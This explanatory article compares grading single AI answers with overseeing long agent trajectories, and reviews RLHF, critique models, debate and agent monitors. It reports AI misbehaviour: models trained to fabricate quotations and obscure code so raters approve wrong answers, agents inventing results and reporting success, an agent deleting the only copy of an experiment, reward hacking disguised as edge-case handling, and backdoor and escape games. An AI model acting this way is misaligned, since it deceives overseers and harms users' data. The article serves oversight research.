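# Grading Single Answers and Overseeing Long Agent Trajectories

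## What changes between grading an answer and overseeing an agent

Human oversight of a language model usually means that a person judges something the model has produced. Developers use these judgements to train models and to decide how far to trust them. Until recently, people nearly always judged a single answer, such as a summary or a reply to a question. Developers have since turned the same models into agents, which pursue a task by repeatedly acting through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading the results. An agent may take ten or several hundred such steps before it stops.

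Answer-level grading means judging one self-contained response at a time, while trajectory-level oversight means judging what an agent did over a whole sequence of steps and what it was working towards. Most research on the mistakes people make when judging AI concerns answers, and how far it applies to agents depends on how the two tasks differ.

### How ratings train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors through a screening test. These raters first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's different outputs for the same prompt. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the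 reward model, to predict which output a rater would prefer. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers without any human grading, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher.

A reward model gives each response a number r. In the usual form, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is

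P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a two-point lead gives answer A about an 88% chance of being preferred. Training picks the scores that best fit raters' choices. The formula does not include correctness, so if raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer gets the higher score and the last stage of training produces more answers like it. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", and developers commonly add a penalty for straying far from the starting model to limit how much training can exploit the proxy's flaws.

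The method depends on raters who can tell good work from bad. In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh Radhakrishnan observes that machine learning has relied heavily on labellers who are more capable than the model, and that we shouldn't expect this to work well once the model is more capable than they are. The rater gap is the difference between what the AI can do and what its rater can reliably judge. When the gap is wide, raters can approve wrong work because it is convincing. The gap depends on the task as much as on the model. Leike (2024) makes a similar point in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where he prefers to think about supervising agents on hard tasks rather than supervising an agent smarter than us, though he regards the two as roughly equivalent.

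The method began with agents, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and players of Atari games. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to pick the better one. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The researchers scored each clip by adding up the predicted reward for each moment in it, though they noted that a reward could instead depend on the whole sequence of observations. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

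Researchers dropped most of this structure when they applied the method to text. Lambert explains that in the standard setup for language models, an episode is one prompt and one response, the reward covers the whole response, and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Agents again act over a sequence of steps, and these sequences are too long for a two-second clip to represent.

### A ten-step trajectory

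*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) defines a trajectory as an ordered list of steps, each made up of a thought the model writes down, an action it takes and the result the environment returns. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) prints a complete trajectory from an early coding agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, which was given the task of fixing a bug in *requests*, a Python library for sending requests to web servers. When a program passed the word GET as raw bytes, the library converted it to text that still included Python's byte marker and quotation marks, and servers answered "404 Not Found".

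1. It searched for the file *sessions.py* and found two copies, one of them probably left over from building the software.
2. It opened the other copy and saw the first 100 of 671 lines.
3. It searched the file for the faulty conversion and found it on line 428.
4. It jumped to that line.
5. It inserted code that decodes the bytes before the conversion.
6. It created an empty test script.
7. It filled the script with a request that used GET as bytes, addressed to a public test website.
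8. It ran the script, and the live website answered with the code for success.
9. It deleted the script.
10. It submitted the change.

The fix passed the benchmark's tests. Yang and colleagues' only criticism was that the agent wrote its own code for this conversion instead of using the library's existing helper function.

A colleague reviewing the submission would see three added lines, one of them a comment. They would not see the request to an outside website, the deleted script, or the order of events. The agent had instructions to reproduce the bug before fixing it and repeated the point in its first thought, but it ran the script only after the edit. Nobody saw the script fail on the old code, so the success in step 8 is weaker evidence than it looks. None of this did any harm here, but the same kinds of omission matter more when an agent takes 200 steps on a machine that holds someone's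 data.

### Five properties of answer-level studies

Studies of answer-level grading tend to share five properties that make raters' performance easy to measure. A long trajectory can lack any of them, though many keep some.

A rater who grades an answer or compares two summaries sees everything being judged. The reviewer of an agent has a transcript, the stored record of the trajectory, which can be incomplete. To save space, SWE-agent replaces each tool output older than the last five with a one-line note. By the time the agent above submitted its fix, its working context no longer included the listing from step 2, which contained the name of the helper function it overlooked. A reviewer who read only that final context would not see the name either. Transcripts can also be false, because the agent writes part of them. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes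 Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found runs in which agents invented a result and reported success.

A person can usually read a whole answer, but reviewing an agent's trajectory can take hours. Even single outputs can be long enough to slow reliable feedback, as Yan and Lipton (2024) point out in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Bouzenia and Pradel measured mean lengths of 34, 29 and 6 steps for three coding agents. One of them, OpenHands, used about 1.2 million tokens (word fragments) per run on average, but that figure counts the accumulated context again each time the model rereads it, so a human would have less to read. The trajectories that Rahman and colleagues collected averaged 28 steps on one software benchmark and 33 on a benchmark of terminal tasks, with some reaching 200. At a minute per step, a 200-step run takes more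 than three hours to review, and a thousand 30-step runs take 500 hours. Investigators of the 2026 attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had about 1,300 transcripts to review.

When graders judge a single answer, a reference answer exists, so an experimenter can count their errors. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) relies on this, using tasks that specialists can do and unaided non-specialists cannot, so that the specialists' answers serve as the key. Agent tasks often come with an outcome check, which tests the final result but not how the agent reached it, and the *requests* bug had one. The agent's steps have no answer key unless somebody makes one. Rahman and colleagues had two annotators independently mark the first mistake in each run, brought in a third for disagreements and discarded the few runs that stayed unresolved.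 The two annotators' agreement on which step contained the first mistake was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but the key still rests on the judgement of people reading transcripts, which is what a study of oversight would want to test.

Raters judge items independently, so misjudging one summary in a batch doesn't affect the next, whereas an agent's steps build on each other. Bouzenia and Pradel describe a repair agent that had found a plausible fix, tried to refine it at its fifth step and submitted an empty edit by mistake. The correct patch was available at step 6, but the confusion extended the run to step 38. A reviewer's mistakes can also depend on each other. If a reviewer misses any given sign of trouble 30% of the time and the misses are independent, the chance of missing five signs is about 0.24% (0.3 to the fifth power). But if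 the reviewer accepted a false premise early on and interprets every later step based on it, the misses are no longer independent, and the chance of missing all five can be as high as 30%.

A single answer has no effect on the world before it is graded, so a bad summary does no damage while it waits for a rater. In step 8 above, however, the request had reached the outside server before anyone could review it. Rahman and colleagues report a much worse case, in which an agent short of disk space deleted a directory holding the only copy of an experiment, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. Developers can partly restore the chance to review before harm occurs by running agents in a sandbox, an environment isolated from anything valuable, or by holding code changes for approval before they take effect. These measures cover only actions that stay inside the sandbox or are held for approval.

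### Cost, or something only the sequence contains

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks the difficulty of supervising very capable AI lies more in the number of its actions than in their subtlety. People could understand any one action given enough time, but they don't have enough time for all of them. He thinks people who worry about this problem tend to picture the wrong case, an action so subtle that no human could ever understand it, though he accepts that such actions are part of the problem.

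Shlegeris argues that a project overseeing many actions can spend only a small part of its resources on each, and that this amount determines how subtle a bad action must be to go undetected. For an arbitrarily subtle action, being too expensive to check is no different from being impossible to check. But he expects much of the risk to come earlier, from models not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that reviewers would miss a dangerous action by such a model if they could spend the project's whole budget on it, but very plausible that they would miss it with the budget they actually have.

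If he is right, the aim is better review per hour of human time. He separates throughput (how many judgements a fixed budget yields) from latency (how long each one takes), because an agent that must wait for approval before each risky action gets less done. He also suggests that larger models may learn more from each label. If so, developers might do best to collect far fewer labels and spend much more on each.

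The opposing position is that some failures exist only in the sequence of actions, or only across many agents, so spending more time on each item doesn't reveal them. A reader commenting on Shlegeris's essay asked what it would mean to understand a maze-solving AI's left turn apart from its whole plan for the maze. The same problem could arise between agents. Suppose one agent copies a password into a settings file for a legitimate reason, and another later publishes the folder, also for a legitimate reason. A reviewer could spend hours on either transcript alone without finding the leak.

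Some of this disagreement is about what counts as one item. A reply in the same discussion treats a whole proposed code change as the item and lets the reviewer consult the full trajectory. On that reading, Shlegeris's claim already covers failures spread over a run, though these take more work to find, possibly much more. A run of 200 steps contains 19,900 pairs of steps, and a thousand runs of 30 steps contain about 450 million. Reviewers don't check every pair, and a good one keeps track of how the steps connect, but the figures give some idea of how quickly the work grows when failures lie in combinations of steps. Another commenter raised the problem of obfuscated arguments, which isn't purely one of quantity. These are long chains of reasoning that contain a flaw even a capable critic cannot locate.

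The evidence can be read both ways. In the deleted experiment, every step looked reasonable locally, which seems to favour the second position. Yet the harm happened in one step, and a reviewer with time to ask what was in the directory might well have caught it. Rahman and colleagues also describe runs that failed with no single decisive mistake. These fit the second position better, but they are failures to finish a task, and a harmful run could behave differently. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled only relationships within a step or between neighbouring steps, because more distant ones were hard to label systematically. That difficulty could come from the amount of work involved, or it could be a sign that distant relationships are a different kind of object.

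Shlegeris suggests measuring how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources behind it, for instance in auditing code for backdoors. In a version for agents, researchers would plant known harms in trajectories and vary how long reviewers spend on each step. The results would support his position if detection kept rising with time, and if reviewers who studied single steps at length caught nearly everything that readers of the whole run caught. They would support the other position if detection levelled off for the single-step reviewers while readers of the whole run kept finding more in the same total hours. For failures across agents, researchers would compare reviewers who read separate transcripts with reviewers who read pooled ones. The experiment would also need a group of specialists, because detection can also level off when reviewers don't know enough to recognise the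 harm.

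## Human raters misled by convincing wrong answers

Raters who approve some wrong answers do limited damage unless training raises their error rate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and had people judge outputs from before and after the training. People approved more of the later outputs, though hardly any more of them were correct.

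The study's models had 7 billion parameters, small even in 2024, and other researchers have since found serious flaws in its question-answering half. It is still the main example of single-answer grading here because it measured false approvals, in which a rater accepts wrong work, using real people and tasks with known answers.

### Two tasks with known answers

In the first task, the model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The researchers took the questions from the QuALITY dataset and cut the four answer options to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had already settled which option was correct.

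The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem. Problems had 34 tests on average.

For the passages, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programs, they hired ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They had started with 45 and 20 people, respectively, and used a trial round to remove those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. Raters had three minutes per question and could see the passage, or ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. The study counted raters as approving an output if they were more than 50% confident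 that it was correct.

The training signal came from cheaper substitutes for human judgement, not from any of these raters. For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained to reproduce earlier human verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two models and pick the better one.

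There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers ran a pilot study to see how people checked programs. Because people wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the later raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one human and another. True correctness had a lower correlation with those verdicts, at 0.49.

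### Approval rose without correctness

The table gives the results for all three rewards. Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely rose. The approximate correctness figures are from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), which re-ran part of the study.

| Task and training reward | Correct outputs | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate | False approvals |
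|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | little change | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | about 52% to about 50% | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | about 35% at first, little change | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The error rate counts both wrong outputs that raters accepted and correct outputs that they rejected, while the last column covers only wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

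Differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise in false approvals, because the researchers measured the rise only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each experiment had about 100 such questions. With a sample that size, chance could move the difference by roughly 13 points either way, so rises of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be noise, though their exact size is uncertain.

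Lower effort doesn't explain the higher error rates either. Raters used the full three minutes on passages before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The increase was also widespread, with error rates rising for 71% and 76% of raters in the two passage experiments and for 90% of those judging programs, although only ten people judged programs.

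### How the errors became harder to spot

On the passages, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but training made it better at doing so. One question was about what would follow from redirecting money towards open-access journals. Before training, the model gave a loose argument for the wrong option. Afterwards, it argued for the same option with what looked like quotations from the passage, which named economists and gave savings in billions of dollars. The rater agreed and cited the statistics as the reason. The trained model also defended a single option in each argument. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which made its arguments easy to reject.

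The trained model's wrong programs tended to pass every test a rater wrote, usually three to five, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full test set and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet the rater recognized only the untrained model's program as wrong. Its faulty logic was in a short, clearly named function. The trained model's program had no such functions and used nested loops that were hard to follow, so the rater relied on tests instead, and the program passed them all.

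Training also removed the mistakes that raters look for first. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The program written before training looked up earlier customers without checking that there were any, a common bug that the rater noticed at once. The program written after training was also wrong, but it had no such obvious bug, and its rater approved it after it passed all five tests the rater had written.

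A model can mislead raters without any internal representation that its answer is wrong. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model Wen and colleagues studied. One possible reason is that this model had no internal record of doing anything wrong, since it had only learned to write in ways that scored well.

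### Training on correctness instead

Wen and colleagues report in an appendix that they repeated the training with rewards based on the true answers. The model earned a point only for picking the correct option or writing a program that passed all the tests. People then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose this time, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. False approvals increased much less than before. On the passages, raters often chose "unsure" because the explanations were unconvincing, as training had not rewarded good ones. On the programs, raters became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better.

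Reinforcement learning doesn't mislead people under every reward. It did so here because the reward didn't match the truth. The programming task gives the cleaner comparison because the researchers changed only the number of tests the reward used. On the passage task they changed two things, because the new reward was based on the right answer and also didn't depend on the argument. Either change could explain the lower rate of false approvals on that task.

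### From scattered errors to systematic ones

In general, optimising against a fallible rater turns some seemingly random errors into systematic ones. The untrained model's wrong answers vary, and a few happen to have qualities that mislead raters. Training makes those qualities common. It can't exploit mistakes that have nothing to do with the answer, such as a slip of the mouse, because no way of writing an answer makes them more likely.

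In an invented example, a model gives 100 wrong answers, 80 of them clumsy and 20 convincing. A rater approves 30% of the clumsy ones and 80% of the convincing ones, which makes 24 + 16 = 40 false approvals. Training then shifts the mix to 30 clumsy and 70 convincing. At the same approval rates, the rater now gives 9 + 56 = 65 false approvals, so the error rate measured before training no longer applies.

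Adding raters helps with scattered errors but can make systematic ones worse. If three such raters make independent mistakes on any given answer, their majority vote approves about 22% of clumsy wrong answers and 90% of convincing ones. Voting cuts false approvals from 40 to about 35 before training but raises them from 65 to about 69 after it. An error rate measured on an untrained model's outputs therefore can't be assumed to hold for a model trained against the same kind of rater.

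### Problems in the code

Wen and colleagues presented their study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 as evidence that misleading answers emerge from ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues originally meant to build on it, but while re-running the general-reward experiment on passages, they noticed that their trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

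They traced this to missing information. The training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage length. They checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o and found that 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model saw only the question, the options and the argument, not the passage. Neither the reward model nor the model being trained could usually tell which answer was right, so training could reward little besides how convincing the argument sounded.

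Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original.

This is strong evidence against reading the passage results as typical of RLHF. But the critics go too far when they attribute the original study's reward hacking (earning a high score by a route the designers did not intend) entirely to the missing text. When they removed the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the pattern they count as reward hacking, rising reward with falling accuracy, did not appear. The new model or the new prompts must have eliminated it, but the critics didn't test the two separately. Their definition is also narrower than the original claim, which was that approval rose while correctness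 stayed roughly level. They ran no experiments with people, so it is unknown whether human raters would still have found the wrong answers from the model in that run more convincing.

The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, and the token limit might itself encourage dense, unreadable code. Nobody has rerun the experiment without these limits. In an earlier forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect on programs.

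In a reply included in the forum version, the original team argues that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest laboratories, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check a long source. A commenter objected that the paper had presented its set-up as natural, and that others had cited it as such. The commenter has a point, because although an appendix table in the paper does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, so few people would have taken the table literally.

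The passage experiments are best treated as an extreme rater gap, in which the reward couldn't reflect the truth even in principle. They provide little evidence about how often ordinary training produces the effect. This limitation applies less to the measurements of people, since the human raters had the whole passage and still approved more of the wrong answers.

### Newer results

Two later studies help test whether the effect depends on those flaws. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, a reported increase of 48%. Misleading language also became more common, including vague hedging, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). On questions about politics, these increases ranged from about 4% to 10%. Because the study counted kinds of language and not mistaken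 verdicts, it is better evidence that training for approval changes how models write than that people then make more errors.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the closer test, though the rater was a model rather than a person. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw the whole problem and the whole visible solution, so its disadvantage was in skill, not information. It voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers kept the reference answers out of training and used them only to evaluate the results.

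In the runs without an opposing critic, accuracy on held-out problems rose to about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth less and less. Training on the reference answers reached about 77%. Eight votes smooth out chance variation, but all eight came from the same model and shared its weaknesses. With an even weaker judge, the decline came sooner. The effect therefore doesn't require truncated inputs or a small model. The early gain shows that a fallible rater can teach a model something useful before the model starts to exploit it.

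### What the design relied on

Wen and colleagues could measure this because their study had most of the properties of answer-level grading. Raters saw each output whole and never judged the same question twice, and wrong programs ran only on the raters' tests. An agent can deprive raters of that full view by changing the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a model that earns a high reward by giving a welcome answer and altering a file unobserved so that the answer appears true.

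Raters in the study had time to read the short arguments but not the whole passage. They had three minutes, and most people need about a quarter of an hour to read a passage of 5,000 tokens. Raters were therefore already sampling the evidence, much as the reviewer of a long transcript has to.

The design depended above all on reference answers. Without them, the researchers would have seen approval rise by 6 to 14 points and could reasonably have reported that the models had improved. Looking at a few examples might not have corrected them because, as Wen and colleagues point out, the same outputs can convince developers too. Reference answers matter just as much for deciding when to stop. Kenton and colleagues knew that accuracy had peaked only because they could check it. A developer without reference answers would have seen only that the reward was still rising.

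## Critiques and debate as help for the rater

Raters who approve convincing wrong answers might do better with help, most obviously from another language model. That model can also be wrong or misleading, so the rater has to get reliable information from an unreliable source. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, which means supervising a system reliably even when it is better at the task than its supervisor. Researchers tested the main forms of help between 2022 and 2024, almost entirely on single answers and with models that newer ones have long since replaced.

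### Questioning a model that knows more

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed testing such help with a method called sandwiching, which uses a model that is better at a task than the participants but worse than specialists. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting the specialists, who grade the results only at the end. This puts the participants in roughly the position everyone would be in with a model that outperformed all experts, except that here specialists can still judge the results.

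Anthropic tried a simplified version in 2022. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The rest came from QuALITY, the reading dataset Wen and colleagues later used. For these, people had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The experiment used existing answer keys in place of the specialists.

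Participants answered 57.2% of the exam questions correctly alone and 75.4% with the assistant. On the stories, their scores rose from 48.6% to 76.8%. The assistant's best scores without a human were 65.6% and 66.9%, so people using the assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone. The experiment was small, with four people per task and 100 questions per condition. Anthropic also excluded one person from each group, who had scored 84% and 89% unaided, because sandwiching requires participants who lack the skill. The researchers acknowledge that this made it harder to observe cases where the assistant failed to help.

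The participants' best techniques were ways of checking the assistant. On the stories, they asked for a supporting quotation and looked for it in the text. The exam questions had no text to search, so participants asked about each option separately, resetting the conversation between questions, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself.

The main failure was overconfidence. When Anthropic pooled the four participants' aided answers to the exam questions, the group reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions and was wrong on 19% of them. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they didn't know enough to check it.

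### Critiques of code

Anthropic's participants had to think of the right questions to ask, whereas OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, offers criticism without being asked. It reads a question and an answer containing code, then writes comments that each quote the part of the answer they address.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They were also supposed to confirm that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew what a good critique should mention. The researchers used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF. When they used only unaltered code, contractors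 agreed less about which critiques were better, and the resulting critics did far worse in automated tests.

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs inserted into code than human contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Reviewers preferred critiques people wrote with CriticGPT's help to critiques people wrote alone more than 60% of the time.

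However, the critique people prefer isn't necessarily correct. The closest evidence to a comparison of accuracy with and without help comes from ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". The researchers asked people to re-examine the answers in which CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, this time with its critique. In 24% of cases, they found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Part of the difference may be due to selection, because the first group included only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

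CriticGPT's main failure is inventing bugs. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also raised more false ones. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that lets developers choose the balance between the two, but they don't know which balance is best for training. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone, but more than people working without it.

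### Two models arguing before a judge

A reviewer who can't tell a real bug from an invented one needs someone to challenge the critic. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The method depends on the hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent can attack them.

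*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debate on hard QuALITY questions with two possible answers. The debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. The judge saw their arguments but not the story. A tool marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word.

The table sets their results beside Anthropic's. Guessing would score 25% on Anthropic's questions and 50% on those in the debates.

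| Task and rater | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with help | Reference level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, people with an assistant (Anthropic) | 57.2% | 75.4% | about 90% (specialists) |
| Timed reading, people with an assistant (Anthropic) | 48.6% | 76.8% | 93.5% (no time limit) |
| Hidden story, model judging a debate (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 76% | 92.5% (judge reads the story) |
| Hidden story, people judging a debate (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 88% | at least 89% (people read the story) |

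Khan and colleagues also tried consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time while the judge questions it. Model judges were right only 54% of the time and people 78%. The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions and choosing the most convincing. This raised judges' accuracy in debates but lowered it in consultancy. The drop resembles what Wen and colleagues found, since in both cases a single model got better at winning approval and had no opponent to point out its errors.

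It is less clear how much the arguments helped. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point to a result from Khan and colleagues' paper that judges did better with verified quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. If that result holds, much of the benefit came from a tool that showed judges genuine quotations from a text they weren't allowed to read.

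Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine tasks, with models as judges. On three tasks the judge couldn't see the source article, and debate helped every judge except the weakest, though all the judges did best when they read the article themselves. On the other tasks the judge saw everything the debaters saw and lacked only their skill, which is closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant for. Debate made little difference on these tasks. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 gained slightly as a judge and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change. Gemini Pro 1.5, judging debates between copies of itself, did worse than when it answered directly.

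The researchers also read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument. A judge can therefore reach the wrong verdict even when a helper has found the mistake.

Debate made the judge less likely to accept a wrong answer that a model had sincerely chosen. A lone consultant that chose its own side persuaded the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones. That could matter in training, though Kenton and colleagues only prompted their models to debate. Google DeepMind did train with an opposing critic in its 2026 mathematics experiment, and reported less reward hacking.

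A debate also forces the judge to choose between two sides that may both be wrong. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) drops this requirement. One critic criticises the answer, a second criticises that critique, and the judge may accept a point both critics agree on or reject both sides.

### How oversight depends on the gap

Most of these experiments used a few pairings of judge and model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, paired many models of different strengths in four games. One player, the Guard, tries to catch or prevent misbehaviour by the other, the Houdini. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard has a rating of G and the Houdini a rating of H, the Guard's chance of winning is

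P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. Each model has a separate rating for each role in each game, and a general rating taken from Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers assume that a game rating stays flat while a model is too weak to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and flattens again once better play is impossible. Whether oversight keeps up as models improve then depends on whether the Guard's rating or its opponent's rises faster with general ability.

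In the debate game, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' stayed level. In Backdoor Code, where the Houdini hides a malfunction in a short program, the Houdini's rating rose faster with general ability than the Guard's. This was because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, though their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard. The other games were Mafia, a party game about identifying a secret killer, and Wargames, a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from its developer over five simulated months.

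Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time give only about 51% overall. The estimates below assume the best number of steps and a gap of 400 general points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's replies about ten times in eleven. They were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who flipped a coin would score 50%.

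These numbers are rough, because the models misbehaved only because their prompts told them to, and the calculation assumes that ratings never level off. The Backdoor Code estimate also looks low compared with the matches, in which even the strongest Houdinis won barely more than 50% of the time against the weakest Guards. The differences between the slopes are more informative, because they suggest that the same increase in ability can favour the overseer in one task and the overseen model in another.

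### Debate about an agent's trajectory

The debaters and critics above dealt mostly with short answers or short programs. *No One Monitor Fits All*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, applied similar methods to overseeing agents. It compared five strategies on two types of agent task, using five models as monitors, which score agents' work for suspect behaviour. In direct monitoring, the monitor judges the agent without help from other models. The alternatives included interrogation and forms of debate. In blind debate, the judge reads only the debaters' arguments, not the trajectory.

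The paper measures success by AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad trajectory a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Blind debate raised GPT-4o's AUC by 0.31, more than 60% of the gap between guessing and perfect separation. Direct monitoring was enough for GPT-5. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, improved less than the stronger models with every strategy.

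The gains therefore seem to be largest for monitors of moderate ability. This fits Kenton and colleagues' results on single answers, where neither the weakest nor the strongest judge benefited on the text questions. A weak judge may be unable to follow the arguments, and a strong one may already see the debaters' points. This is awkward for scalable oversight, which needs critiques and debate to help when the rater is much weaker than the agent.

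Blind debate was the best strategy on average across the five models, but that average can hide large differences between them. A gain of 0.31 for one monitor raises it by 0.06 even if the others don't change. The best strategy varied with both the monitor and the kind of task, so a developer would still have to test the combination it plans to use.

Showing the judge more information could also make its verdicts worse. On reward-hacking tasks, the agents' reasoning misled judges who could see it. For example, an agent that special-cases a test might describe this as handling an unusual input, and the judge might accept that description.

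This is the reverse of what happened with the withheld articles, where judges did best when they read the source themselves. A plausible explanation is that the author of a science-fiction story has no stake in a quiz about it, whereas an agent writes much of the trajectory it is judged on. A judge who reads the whole trajectory therefore gets the agent's defence along with the evidence. In a blind debate, the judge doesn't see that defence unless a debater repeats it, but has to rely on the debaters for the facts.

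### When the judge cannot check the evidence

Help with a single answer works best when it directs the rater to something they can check, such as a quotation from the story or a line of code. CriticGPT relies on this by attaching each comment to a piece of the answer. McAleese and colleagues note that they tested it on short snippets, without multiple files, and did not study bugs spread over many lines. OpenAI also listed long, complex tasks and dispersed errors among the unsolved problems.

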